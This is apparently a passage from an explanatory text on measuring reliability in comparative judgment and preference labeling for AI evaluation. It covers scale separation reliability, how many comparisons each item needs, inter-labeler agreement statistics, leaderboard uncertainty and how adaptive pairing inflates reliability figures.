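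Kinnear and colleagues had far more data. They searched for studies in any field that had used the method, contacted the researchers behind 102 papers, and obtained the original choices from 101 judging sessions. Three-quarters of the sessions came from education, while others covered subjects such as cold-brew coffee and the relative worth of cabinet posts in Brazil. The median SSR was 0.91 and the median split-half reliability was 0.79. SSR passed 0.7 in 96 of the sessions, but split-half reliability did so in only 68.

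In the 64 sessions known not to have used adaptive pairing, SSR and split-half reliability had a correlation of 0.86. But split-half reliability was lower than halving the data would explain. On the line that Kinnear and colleagues fitted, an SSR of 0.80 corresponds to a split-half reliability of 0.58, whereas halving the data should lower reliability only to about 0.67. This is probably because judges differ from one another in ways that the standard errors leave out.

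### How many comparisons each item needs

Published advice on the number of comparisons per item ranges from about 10 to 41, partly because sources count differently. Kinnear and colleagues use the usual rule of thumb of ten comparisons per item, under which each item appears in 20 comparisons because each comparison involves two items. The other recommendations and the table below count appearances.

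| Aim | Appearances per item | Total comparisons for 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| SSR of 0.7 | 10–14 | 500–700 |
| SSR of 0.8 | 20 | 1,000 |
| SSR of 0.9 | 26–37 | 1,300–1,850 |
| SSR that closely matches benchmark reliability | 41 | 2,050 |

The figures for 0.7 and 0.9 come from Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019). *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* covered 49 assessments and compared several features of each project, including the number of judges and the number of items. Only the number of appearances per item had a clear relationship with SSR. Reliability was more likely to level off, so that much extra work brought little improvement, when the judges were experts or fellow students than when they were novices.

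The standard error formula shows why these numbers are about right for essays, and when they would be wrong. In the Belgian project on having children, each text appeared in about 18 comparisons, and a realistic true variance for such texts is 1.59. When software pairs texts with that much spread at random, many comparisons are one-sided and provide little information. As a result, p(1 − p) averages about 0.15 per comparison, compared with 0.25 for an even match. The mean squared error is then about 1 / (18 × 0.15), or 0.37, and SSR should be 1.59 / (1.59 + 0.37), or 0.81. Verhavert and colleagues' 2017 paper lists the same figure for the project.

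The same calculation gives approximate requirements for other sets, assuming random pairs, a normal spread of quality and judges who share one standard.

| True variance of the items | Appearances for SSR of 0.7 | For 0.8 | For 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (similar items) | 23 | 39 | 88 |
| 1.59 (the Belgian texts) | 10 | 17 | 38 |
| 3 (very varied items) | 7 | 12 | 26 |

A developer who wants to separate answers that are all fairly good (the top row) needs more than twice as many comparisons as a school with an ordinary mix of essays, so advice based on essays will be too optimistic for the developer.

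The recommendation of 41 is instead meant to keep even the low end of the range of SSR estimates no more than 0.10 below the benchmark reliability. In *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022) simulated sets of 20 to 100 items with true variances from 0 to 3. They added random comparisons one at a time, up to 200 per item, recalculated SSR after each, and ran every combination 100 times. Because they had set the true values themselves, they could see how many comparisons it took for SSR to settle near the benchmark.

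The number of appearances this took depended heavily on the set. For 100 items with the Belgian variance of 1.59, 18 were enough. For 20 items with a variance of 0.5, it took 41, the most in any condition with a true variance above zero. Crompvoets and colleagues recommended 41 for general use, to be safe, because the true variance isn't known in advance. A stricter margin of 0.05 would require 72 appearances in the same condition, and a margin of 0.01 would require more than 200.

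SSR is trustworthy, whether high or low, when each item appears in 41 comparisons. A scale with fewer may still be good, as Crompvoets and colleagues point out, but its SSR is weaker evidence of that. A school that knows from past years that its essays vary widely has little reason to double its teachers' workload to reach 41, but a researcher with 20 items of a new kind has more reason to collect that many.

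Kinnear and colleagues looked for an SSR high enough to suggest that new judges would produce a similar scale. They split each group of judges in half and compared the SSR of one half with the correlation between the halves. When that SSR was above 0.8, the correlation was above 0.7 in 32 of 35 cases. They therefore recommended raising the threshold for an acceptable SSR from 0.7 to 0.8, and found that 20 appearances per item were usually enough to reach it.

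The new threshold would change whether some existing results count as reliable. *Howzat?* (2024) used comparative judgment to assess hints for novice programmers, some written by people and some by AI. The reliability scores for its four sets of hints were 0.73, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.60. Three of the four pass at 0.7, but none passes at 0.8. The hints may still differ in quality, but ranking individual hints would require more comparisons.

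However, more comparisons do not guarantee a reliable scale. In Kinnear and colleagues' data, doubling the appearances per item was associated with an increase of only about 0.02 in SSR and 0.05 in split-half reliability. The number of appearances explained 28% of the variation in SSR between sessions. Three sessions had an SSR below 0.8 despite more than 100 appearances per item. In those sessions, members of the public compared samples of coffee, ice cream and pizza, and people's tastes in food differ.

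The choice of judges can matter as much as the number of comparisons. In one assessment that Verhavert and colleagues describe in the 2017 paper, nine medical professors judged 22 students' reflections on their internships, and SSR was 0.77 with about 19 appearances per text. When 35 laypeople judged the same texts, SSR was 0.67, although each text appeared about 30 times. The laypeople may have disagreed more, or they may have seen less difference between the texts.

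In another case, seven recruitment consultants judged 42 CVs with an SSR of 0.88, while two groups of about 50 psychology students reached 0.62 and 0.66. Each CV appeared in 15 of the students' comparisons and 22 of the consultants', but this explains only part of the gap, because with 15 appearances the consultants' SSR would still have been about 0.83.

### When SSR is too high

Choosing pairs adaptively inflates SSR, but SSR can also overstate reliability when pairs are chosen at random, mainly because judges hold different standards. The standard error formula assumes that every choice is independent. If one judge makes 200 choices and favors vivid imagery, that preference affects all 200 in the same way, but it is counted as information about the essays.

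Suppose four judges compare a set of answers many times. The quality that all judges would recognize has a variance of 1.0. Each judge's personal taste adds a variance of 0.8, which falls to 0.2 when the fit averages over the four judges. Estimation error adds 0.1, so the fitted values have a variance of 1.3. Scale separation reliability (SSR) subtracts only the estimation error, so it is 1.2 / 1.3, or 0.92. A scale from four new judges with different tastes would correlate with the first at only about 1.0 / 1.3, or 0.77. More comparisons by the original four would raise SSR further but would not remove their tastes from the scale.

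Split-half reliability exposes this problem because the two halves contain different people. One unpublished study in Kinnear and colleagues' collection, with only nine judges, all novices, had an SSR of 0.76 but a split-half reliability of 0.26. Differing standards may not explain the whole gap, because with so few judges each half may also have had too little data. But anyone who saw only the SSR would have accepted the scale under the old threshold. Kinnear and colleagues repeat earlier advice to use at least ten judges, and suggest reporting split-half reliability whenever a project applies the method to unfamiliar material. Such a gap doesn't establish whether some judges are wrong or whether they value different things.

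SSR can also be too high when the items hardly differ. In some of Crompvoets and colleagues' simulations, all the items were equally good, so the correct SSR was zero. With 30 items, SSR overestimated reliability until each item had appeared about 25 times. Some items had won more often by chance, and the analysis treated part of that variation as differences in quality. Crompvoets and colleagues consider SSR usable when the true variance is at least 1, the pairs are not adaptive and the judges share the same standard. The analyst controls only the choice of pairs, has to estimate the true variance from the same data and can't tell from SSR whether the judges agree.

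With too few comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model also tends to push values too far apart. In the extreme case, an essay wins every time and its value has no upper limit. Software usually deals with this by adjusting the number of wins. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, describe the most common method, which by default changes 20 wins out of 20 to 19.7 and no wins to 0.3. Against average opponents, the unbeaten essay then has odds of 19.7 to 0.3, or a value of 4.2 logits. If the analyst had chosen 19.9 instead, the value would be 5.3, and the judges' choices don't determine which is right.

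Hamilton and Tawn warn that exaggerated values also raise the usual reliability figures. In their simulations of 100 items with 20 random comparisons each, all four adjustments they tried removed much of the exaggeration. The risk is therefore greater with sparser data or no adjustment. Hamilton and Tawn also found that papers rarely make clear what adjustment the researchers used, so readers often can't tell whether the values were adjusted.

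### SSR on a model leaderboard

A leaderboard with thousands of votes per model will almost always have an excellent SSR. On Chatbot Arena in January 2024, models had about 8,000 votes each, which gave a standard error of about 4 points at best. If the models' scores had a standard deviation of 100 points, their variance would be 10,000 and the mean squared error 16, so SSR would be 0.998. An SSR that high would be good evidence that the leaderboard can separate strong models from weak ones.

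Most readers care about the order at the top, where the differences are much smaller. In November 2026, only 34 points separated the first model from the fifteenth. If the fifteen scores were evenly spaced, their variance would be about 110. With the same standard errors of 4 points, SSR for these models alone would be (110 − 16) / 110, or about 0.85. The leader was seven points ahead of the second model. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is the square root of 16 + 16, or 5.7 points, so the lead would be only 1.2 standard errors, even with an SSR of 0.998 for the whole board.

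The standard errors of individual scores and the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold are therefore more useful here than SSR. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) similarly argues that reliability measures in education should reflect uncertainty about ranks. A model with 43,000 votes, the average in November 2026, could have a standard error below 2 points, but a model new to the board starts with no votes.

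The problem of the four judges poses little risk to Arena, because its voters cast about three votes each and no one person's taste can move a score much. The risk is much greater for a ranking that relies on a small panel, whether of experts or of AI judges that each make thousands of choices. Two recent papers propose statistical models for such cases. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) estimates how sharply each judge distinguishes between better and worse models, which a standard Bradley–Terry fit ignores. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) also lets each judge depart from the shared ranking, so two judges can prefer different models without either being careless.

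Even with many voters, a single score per model can hide disagreement among them. Suppose half the voters prefer model A to model B by 1 logit, and the other half prefer B by the same amount. The two models will tie, with tiny standard errors. A split-half check, which divides the voters at random, will not reveal the disagreement because each half will contain both kinds of voter and produce the same tie. It also cannot detect problems with the mix of prompts or a general preference for long answers, because both halves will share them.

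## Measuring agreement among people who label AI output

Scale separation reliability (SSR) is not available for training data with one label per pair, so developers show a sample of the pairs to other labelers, or to the same labelers again, and check how often the choices match. Several statistics measure this agreement, and the same labels can score well on one and poorly on another.

### Percent agreement

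Percent agreement is the share of pairs of outputs on which two labelers make the same choice. If they both judge 200 pairs and match on 146, it is 73%. With more than two labelers, analysts usually calculate agreement for every two labelers and average the results.

The best-known agreement figures come from three early projects. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes how OpenAI trained a model to write summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early assistant from Anthropic.

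| Project | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Labelers with each other, training data | 72% |
| OpenAI summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% ± 4% |
| InstructGPT | Labelers who produced training data, with each other | 72.6% ± 1.5% |
| InstructGPT | Separate labelers hired as a check, with each other | 77.3% ± 1.3% |
| Early Anthropic assistant | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% |

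Later papers often list Anthropic's 63% figure beside the others, but it does not measure agreement among crowdworkers. Anthropic also let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant and did not select them for agreement. The separate group of InstructGPT labelers took no screening test, yet they agreed more often than the labelers who had passed one.

The agreement rate can depend heavily on how ties are counted. Suppose two labelers judge 100 pairs. They pick the same winner in 50, pick opposite winners in 16, and both call a tie in 6. In the other 28, only one of them calls a tie. Counting only exact matches gives 56% agreement. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) adds half a point when only one person calls a tie, which would give 70% here (the project's own labelers scored 72%). The OpenAI summarization team excluded every pair on which either person was indifferent when it compared labelers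 with researchers. That rule would leave 66 pairs here, with agreement on 50 of them, or 76%.

Agreement also depends on what labelers are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.7% of the time. When the researchers asked about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement was 69.0% and 66.5%. A single overall question leaves each labeler to decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness, so two people who see the same strengths and faults can still choose differently. Agreement varies by type of task too. In *HREF* (2024), where four labelers judged each pair, agreement averaged 67% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task.

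### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose each of two labelers picks the better answer with probability q, independently of the other. Both are right with probability q², and both are wrong with probability (1 − q)². With only two options, two labelers who are both wrong also agree, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If two labelers each have a probability q = 0.84 of picking the better answer, they are both right 70.6% of the time and both wrong 2.6% of the time, so they agree on about 73% of pairs. Agreement of 73% therefore implies that each labeler is right about 84% of the time, which is more encouraging than the agreement rate itself. This inference assumes that every pair has a better answer, both labelers are equally accurate, all pairs are equally hard, and one labeler's mistakes are unrelated to the other's.

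If two labelers differ in accuracy, with chances q and r of being right, they agree with probability qr + (1 − q)(1 − r). Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers would agree 63% of the time if the researchers were right on 84% of pairs and the crowdworkers on 69%.

If some pairs are harder than others, the 84% estimate is too high. In the extreme case, both labelers are always right on 46% of the pairs and guess on the other 54%. They agree on all of the easy pairs and half of the rest, which still gives 73% agreement, but each labeler is right only 73% of the time. As long as the labelers do no worse than guessing on any pair, 73% agreement is consistent with an average accuracy between 73% and 84%.

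In the summarization project, taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If all the pairs were equally hard and labelers' mistakes were independent, agreement would be expected to rise to about 78%. If every pair were either obvious or pure guesswork, a majority vote would not help. The result is close to the first prediction, but the comparison is rough because it depends on how often the researchers agreed with one another, and that figure was uncertain by several points.

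A shared bias does more damage because it leaves agreement high while accuracy falls. If labelers pick the more appealing answer 84% of the time, and that answer is better in 80% of pairs, two labelers agree 73% of the time but each picks the better answer only 70% of the time. If appeal were unrelated to quality, they would agree just as often but be right half the time. In the Sydney example, 95 of 100 labelers chose the wrong answer. Two picked at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so the formula gives an accuracy of 95% when the true accuracy is 5%.

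Labelers can agree with each other because they missed the same error. Anthropic's instructions told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. Two labelers who don't click the links can agree on such a response without noticing the problem.

Under the simple formula, agreement between labelers doesn't limit how well a model could predict their choices, though people sometimes treat it as a ceiling. Someone who always picked the better answer would match an 84%-accurate labeler 84% of the time, while a second 84%-accurate labeler would match that labeler only 73% of the time. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students judged 300 pairs of Chinese answers, with ties allowed. The students agreed with each other on 77% to 80% of the pairs, but six AI models matched one of the students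 on 83% to 90%. The models may have judged more consistently than the other two students did, or they may have shared that student's tastes, and we can't tell which from the percentages.

### Correcting for chance

Two labelers who toss coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

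Expected agreement is calculated from how often each labeler uses each option. If the software randomizes the order of the responses and there are no ties, each labeler picks the response on the left about half the time, and expected agreement is 0.5. Agreement of 73% then gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.46, and agreement of 63% gives 0.26.

A tie option lowers the agreement expected by chance. If both labelers choose left 40% of the time, right 40% and tie 20%, they will match by chance on 36% of pairs (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04). Agreement of 73% then gives a kappa of 0.58. Two projects that report the same percentage may therefore differ considerably in how much their labelers agreed beyond chance.

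Kappa compares two people who have judged the same items. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of labelers, each of whom may have judged only some of the items:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For the labelers with 73% agreement and no ties, alpha is 1 − 0.27 / 0.5, or 0.46 again. Alpha can also give larger disagreements more weight. On a five-step scale, if two labelers prefer the same response but one calls it "much better" and the other "slightly better", that can count as a small disagreement, while choosing opposite winners can count as a large one. An alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state how they weighted disagreements.

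Both statistics can differ sharply from percent agreement when one option is rare. In one text-coding task in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), people deciding whether texts contained negative campaigning agreed 98.7% of the time, but alpha was 0.869. These figures are consistent if only about one text in twenty contained negative campaigning, because people guessing at that rate would agree on about 90% of the texts by chance. Preference labels mostly don't have this problem, because randomizing the order of the two outputs makes each side about equally likely to be chosen.

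When the software randomizes the left-right order of responses separately for each labeler, the analyst has to convert each "left" or "right" choice into the response it refers to before comparing labelers. Otherwise, even if two labelers always prefer the same response, their labels will match only half the time and alpha will be about zero.

### One rater and the average of several

When people score responses instead of choosing between them, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation. It divides the variation in scores into three parts: differences between the responses, differences in how generous the raters are, and everything left over, such as individual tastes and lapses of attention. The version for a single rater is the share that comes from the responses:

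one rater = responses / (responses + raters + leftover)

Averaging the scores of k different people divides the other two parts by k:

average of k raters = responses / (responses + (raters + leftover) / k)

In one set of text responses, described below, the variance in scores was 59.4 from differences between responses, 170.9 from differences in rater generosity, and 470.2 from everything else. A single rater's scores therefore have an intraclass correlation of 59.4 / 700.5, or 0.085, and the average of nine raters reaches about 0.45. Completely removing differences in generosity, as a pairwise comparison would, raises the single-rater figure only to 0.11.

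The Spearman–Brown formula makes the same conversion without the three parts. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average of k is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The Spearman-Brown formula, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), estimates the reliability of the average of k raters' scores from r, the average correlation between two raters. With r at 0.31 and nine raters, the estimated reliability is 2.79 / 3.48, or about 0.80. Setting k to 2 gives the usual correction for a split-half correlation. The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it counts the effect of a taste they all share as a real difference between the responses.

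Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, applied these measures to preference data in text and speech. They took 100 exchanges from a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, each with two responses, and converted the responses to speech. Of 106 people recruited online, 94 passed an attention check. About half read the responses and the rest heard them. For each of 20 prompts, each person rated both responses on a slider from 1 to 100, with the numbers hidden, then chose the better one or marked a tie. Every response received about nine ratings in each format.

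| | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation, one rater | 0.241 | 0.312 |
| Range of uncertainty (95%) | 0.170–0.299 | 0.229–0.378 |
| Intraclass correlation, average of about nine | 0.738 | 0.806 |
| Range of uncertainty (95%) | 0.646–0.792 | 0.732–0.848 |

The differences in reliability between text and speech are small enough to be due to chance. By the conventional cutoffs, a single rater's reliability is poor in both formats, while the reliability of nine raters' average is good for speech and just short of good for text. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates reliability for other panel sizes.

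| Raters averaged | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

These figures describe scores for single responses, and they overstate how reliable the data are as a source of preference labels. The 200 responses answer 100 different prompts, so the intraclass correlation also counts agreement that the answers to one prompt were better than the answers to another. A preference label depends only on the gap between two answers to the same prompt, which is often small. Broukhim and colleagues found that the response one rater scored higher also had the higher panel average on only 60% of prompts for speech and 61% for text, where guessing would give about 50%.

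Even panels of raters often disagreed on which response won. On a subset of 30 prompts, the researchers repeatedly split the raters for each format into random halves and compared the winners. The halves agreed on 54% of prompts for text and 56% for speech. The 0.085 above comes from the text ratings of these prompts, so they were harder than average, and each half had only four or five ratings per response. Still, a developer who saw only the 0.738 would not have expected agreement this low.

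Over all 100 prompts in the study, people who read the responses and people who listened to them favored the same response 53% of the time. Two halves of the same group agreed hardly more often, so this figure alone is little evidence that format changes people's preferences. A statistical model gives some separate evidence for an effect, because it fitted the ratings significantly better when it let the effect of format differ by prompt. When the prompt asked for an interesting fact about fish, for example, readers preferred a response with three facts (82 points to 48), while listeners preferred the one with a single fact (91 to 58).

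The choices people made after rating the responses had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.031 for text and 0.010 for speech. Broukhim and colleagues attribute these low values to the coding problem described above, since they recorded the choices by position and varied the order of the responses.

An intraclass correlation can be low even when people give similar scores, because it depends on how much the scores vary between responses. In a follow-up, 22 people heard the earlier conversation read aloud in one voice before rating the responses, and the single-rater intraclass correlation fell to 0.032. Ten of the 22 gave nearly the same score to everything, which left little variation between responses.

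Some rating tasks produce far higher figures. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated AI responses, and their averaged ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.996. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that corresponds to about 0.965 for a single rater. Developers therefore have to measure single-rater reliability on their own material rather than rely on a figure from another project.

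### How weak labels give a stable average

Suppose model A's answers are only slightly better than model B's, so that each labeler prefers A's answer 60% of the time on any prompt. Two labelers will agree on 52% of prompts, and kappa will be 0.04. Despite this low agreement, 1,000 labels are enough to show almost beyond doubt that people prefer A overall, because the share of wins for A has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which puts 60% more than six standard errors above an even split. The same labels are nearly useless for deciding which of two particular answers is better.

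In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare versions of a chatbot's answer that had an advertisement at the front, early in the answer, late in it, or at the end. The study used 258 conversations, each with six pairs of positions. Twelve annotators answered six questions about every pair, once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once without the mark. The dataset contains 18,576 judgments, with one label kept for each question about each pair, with and without the mark.

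The researchers tested the stability of the four positions' Bradley–Terry scores by randomly splitting the conversations, rather than the annotators, into halves. After the Spearman–Brown correction, split-half reliability for overall preference was 0.975 with the sponsorship mark and 0.966 without it.

The individual labels were much less predictable. The best model that Ai and colleagues tested, which they had trained on other labels from the same project, correctly predicted whether the label was A, B or tie for 50.5% of the labels on marked advertisements and 55.8% on unmarked ones. Some of the errors may be due to the model's limitations, and because each question had only one label, nobody can measure how often a second person would have agreed. But the fitted scores also imply that choices varied a lot. For unmarked advertisements, the late position scored 0.352, the end 0.281 and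 the front 0.132. Ignoring ties and presentation order, the late position should beat the front in 0.352 / (0.352 + 0.132), or 73%, of choices, and should beat the end in only 56%.

The correlations of 0.966 and 0.975 each compare only two sets of four scores, so they can be high simply because people consistently dislike one position. The same twelve annotators also contributed to both halves, so the figures do not show that twelve other people would produce the same scores.

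A training set with one label per pair relies on weak individual labels, with no stable average for any particular pair. If its labels resemble the text ratings of Broukhim and colleagues, the relevant figure is 0.241, for single ratings, rather than 0.738, for averaged ratings.

The number of labels can also overstate the number of independent judgments. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the developers converted each ranking into comparisons between every pair of responses. One person's ranking of nine responses produces 36 comparisons, all affected by that person's taste in style and any misreading of the prompt. The developers found that these comparisons were so closely related that shuffling them into one dataset made the reward model overfit, so they kept each prompt's comparisons together.

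Paying nine people to judge every pair would be expensive, so it makes sense to add labelers where a single one is least informative. Broukhim and colleagues asked an AI model to rate the same responses. A single person matched the panel's winner 76% to 78% of the time on the fifth of prompts where the model's two ratings differed most, but only 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing, on the fifth where they differed least. The researchers suggest two raters for prompts with a wide gap, which costs a third less than using three, and three raters for the rest, though three may still be too few when the responses are nearly equal.

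### The same person, asked again

Two labelers may disagree because they want different things, or because either might choose differently if asked again. Having one person judge the same pair twice measures only that person's inconsistency.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their own earlier judgments. People compared two chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on stored information about the person and the other did not. Agreement with other labelers would be a poor check here, since the question was which answer each user would rather receive. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

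| First choice | Same response preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If each person had a settled preference and picked the matching answer with the same probability each time, a 68% match rate would imply that this probability was 0.80. The comparison is slightly unfair to the participants because they could also answer "about the same". Some of the 24 answers that changed may have moved only to the middle of the scale, and random answers would match less than half the time.

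The sample is too small for firm conclusions. With 75 repeats, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, and the true uncertainty is larger because the repeats came from only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be chance, though its direction is unsurprising. The researchers still acted on it by using only "much better" choices to test their reward model, which left 291 pairs out of 821 usable judgments. Anthropic's early project dropped only the comparisons with the weakest available preference.

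*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports more consistent repeat judgments. People rated the same pairs again in reverse order after a substantial delay, and every new rating was within one point of the old one on a five-point scale. But they rated how similar the two responses were, not which was better. Agreement within one point would also be a loose standard for preferences, since one point separates "slightly better" from "about the same".

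*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger human test, in which twenty graduate students compared answers to 50 questions. Each pair appeared in both orders, and the two orders went to different students so that no one could simply remember an earlier choice. The verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. These figures combine the effect of order, each student's inconsistency and real differences between students, so they don't measure self-consistency and are more comparable to InstructGPT's agreement rates than to the results of the memory study.

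The same paper reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest AI judges it tested, gave contradictory judgments on 25.0% of hard pairs when the order of the two outputs changed. Feng and colleagues compared the AI with itself but the students with one another, so these results don't show that the AI is more consistent than a person.

The answers in the easy pairs came from six models of very different ability, while those in the hard pairs all came from one model. Students spent an average of 7.3 minutes on an easy pair and 10.4 on a hard one. According to Lambert, developers generally want preference data on responses from the model they are training or its close relatives. Their pairs will therefore usually resemble the hard ones, and an agreement rate measured on answers from a strong model and a weak one will make their data look more reliable than it is.

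AI judges can be more consistent than people when they repeat a task. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and an AI model judged the sections of the same 50 research papers in two rounds, and the model's judgments changed less between rounds. The researchers warn that this does not make the model more accurate, because it may have the same systematic bias in both rounds.

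## Choosing pairs adaptively and how this inflates reliability

Random pairing spends some of the judges' time on one-sided comparisons, such as an excellent essay against a dreadful one, which add little information to the scale. Adaptive pairing uses earlier results to choose the next pair, usually two items that seem close in quality. This reduces the number of comparisons needed, but it also spreads the fitted scores too far apart, which led researchers to report inflated reliability figures for several years.

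### Why a close contest carries more information

The standard error of an item's value depends on the sum of p(1 − p) over its comparisons, so p(1 − p) measures how much information one comparison adds. It is largest when the two items are equally good.

| Gap between the items (logits) | Chance that the better one wins | p(1 − p) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
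| 0.67 | 66% | 0.22 | 90% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.15 | 60% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 0.07 | 28% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 7% |

Random pairs of the Belgian texts on having children averaged about 0.15, so 18 comparisons per text added up to 2.7. Eleven comparisons between perfectly matched texts would supply as much. No project can save all seven of the other comparisons, because the software has to match items on rough estimates of their true values.

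The most informative pairs are also the hardest to judge, so agreement should be lower on adaptively chosen pairs than on random pairs of the same answers.

Pollitt's version of the idea, adaptive comparative judgment, came out of a project at Goldsmiths, University of London, to assess school design work online. In *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, Kimbell (2021) recalls an early trial in which six judges sat around a table with 20 paper portfolios and kept having to wait for one another. Once the portfolios were on a website, any judge could see any pair at any time, and software could choose the pairs.

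The software worked in rounds, and each portfolio appeared at least once per round. The first round used random pairs. For the next three, the software paired portfolios that had won the same number of comparisons, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. It then fitted a scale, which it refitted after every round, and looked for pairs about 0.67 logits apart. At that distance the better portfolio should win two times in three. Judges found these comparisons manageable, and each one still provides 90% of the maximum information. In a 2009 trial, 28 judges compared 357 portfolios over 17 rounds, and Pollitt reported a reliability of 0.95.

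### A reliability of 0.97

Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, tried the method on 564 geography essays from an exam that students in England usually take at 17. After three rounds that paired essays with similar numbers of wins, the software paired essays with similar fitted values. The 23 judges, all teachers or examiners, made 3,519 comparisons, or 2.2% of the possible pairs. Each essay appeared in about 12 comparisons.

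The reliability was 0.97. With random pairs, each item typically has to appear in 26 to 37 comparisons for a project to reach 0.9. Whitehouse and Pollitt contrasted the result with a correlation of 0.59 between markers on a similar question. The 0.97 was remarkably high, although it describes a scale built from many choices, whereas the 0.59 describes single marks.

The scale behind it was strangely wide, however. The fitted values had a standard deviation of 4.96 logits and ran from −12.7 to 10.5. If these values were accurate, the worst essay would beat the best about once in 12 billion comparisons, and an essay one standard deviation above the average would beat an average essay more than 99% of the time. Teachers rarely agree that well about essays, and the values correlated at only 0.63 with the essays' marks in the real exam.

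The reliability is high because the fitted values are widely spread. Their average error was 0.81 logits, which gives a mean squared error of 0.66. Their variance was 24.6, so the SSR was 0.97. With the same errors but a standard deviation of 2, the SSR would have been 0.84.

### Reliability from random choices

Bramley examined adaptive pairing in a 2015 report for Cambridge Assessment. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015), which summarizes the work, states that adaptive pairing can produce an SSR above 0.8 from random data, when the correct value is zero. An SSR that high would pass even the stricter threshold that Kinnear and colleagues later proposed.

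The inflation also appears in simulations where the judges, like real ones, do not choose at random. *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments* (De Vrindt, Van den Noortgate and Debeer, 2022) cites a report by Bramley, which found that an adaptive project with a true reliability of 0.70 could be expected to produce an SSR of 0.95.

Pollitt objected that these simulations did not resemble real assessments, and ran others with a wider true spread of quality, which he took from earlier adaptive projects. Bramley and his colleague Sylvia Vitello called this circular, because the dispute was about whether adaptive pairing had inflated the spread in those projects.

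### How eight equal essays spread apart

To see where the extra spread comes from, suppose eight essays are equally good, so every comparison is a coin toss. The software runs three rounds, pairing essays that have the same number of wins.

After the first round, four essays have one win and four have none. In the second round, each essay meets another with the same record, which leaves two essays with two wins, four with one, and two with none. After the third round, one essay has three wins, three have two, three have one, and one has none.

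Random pairing would give the same win counts on average, because one essay in eight would still win all three coin tosses. Adaptive pairing differs in which opponents each essay faces.

Under random pairing, the three essays that lost to the top one would have about three wins between them, because each would win about one of its other two comparisons. When winners meet winners, their total averages 4.5. The third-round opponent already had two wins, the second-round opponent had one and would win its last comparison half the time, and the first-round opponent would average one. In the Bradley–Terry model, a win over a strong opponent is better evidence of quality than a win over a weak one, so the top essay gets a higher estimate than it would under random pairing. The bottom essay gets a lower one because it lost to opponents that were also losing.

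The effect is large even after three rounds. This example uses one possible set of results for each kind of pairing, both with the win counts above, fitted with the usual adjustment that counts three wins out of three as 2.7. The top essay is estimated at 2.4 logits above average with random pairs and 3.2 with adaptive ones. The standard deviation of the estimates rises from 1.3 to 1.9, which doubles the variance, although the true spread is zero in both cases. The standard errors are still very large with so few comparisons, so SSR is only about 0.1 for the adaptive results, but it is below zero for the random ones.

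Additional random comparisons would soon expose the mistake. If the top and bottom essays were compared repeatedly, judges would prefer each one half the time and the two values would move back together. Adaptive software rarely makes that comparison, because the two essays now seem too far apart for the result to be informative. In Bramley and Vitello's words, adaptivity "capitalizes on chance". Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer explain in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm* that the software chooses pairs using unreliable early estimates and then becomes less likely to collect evidence that contradicts them.

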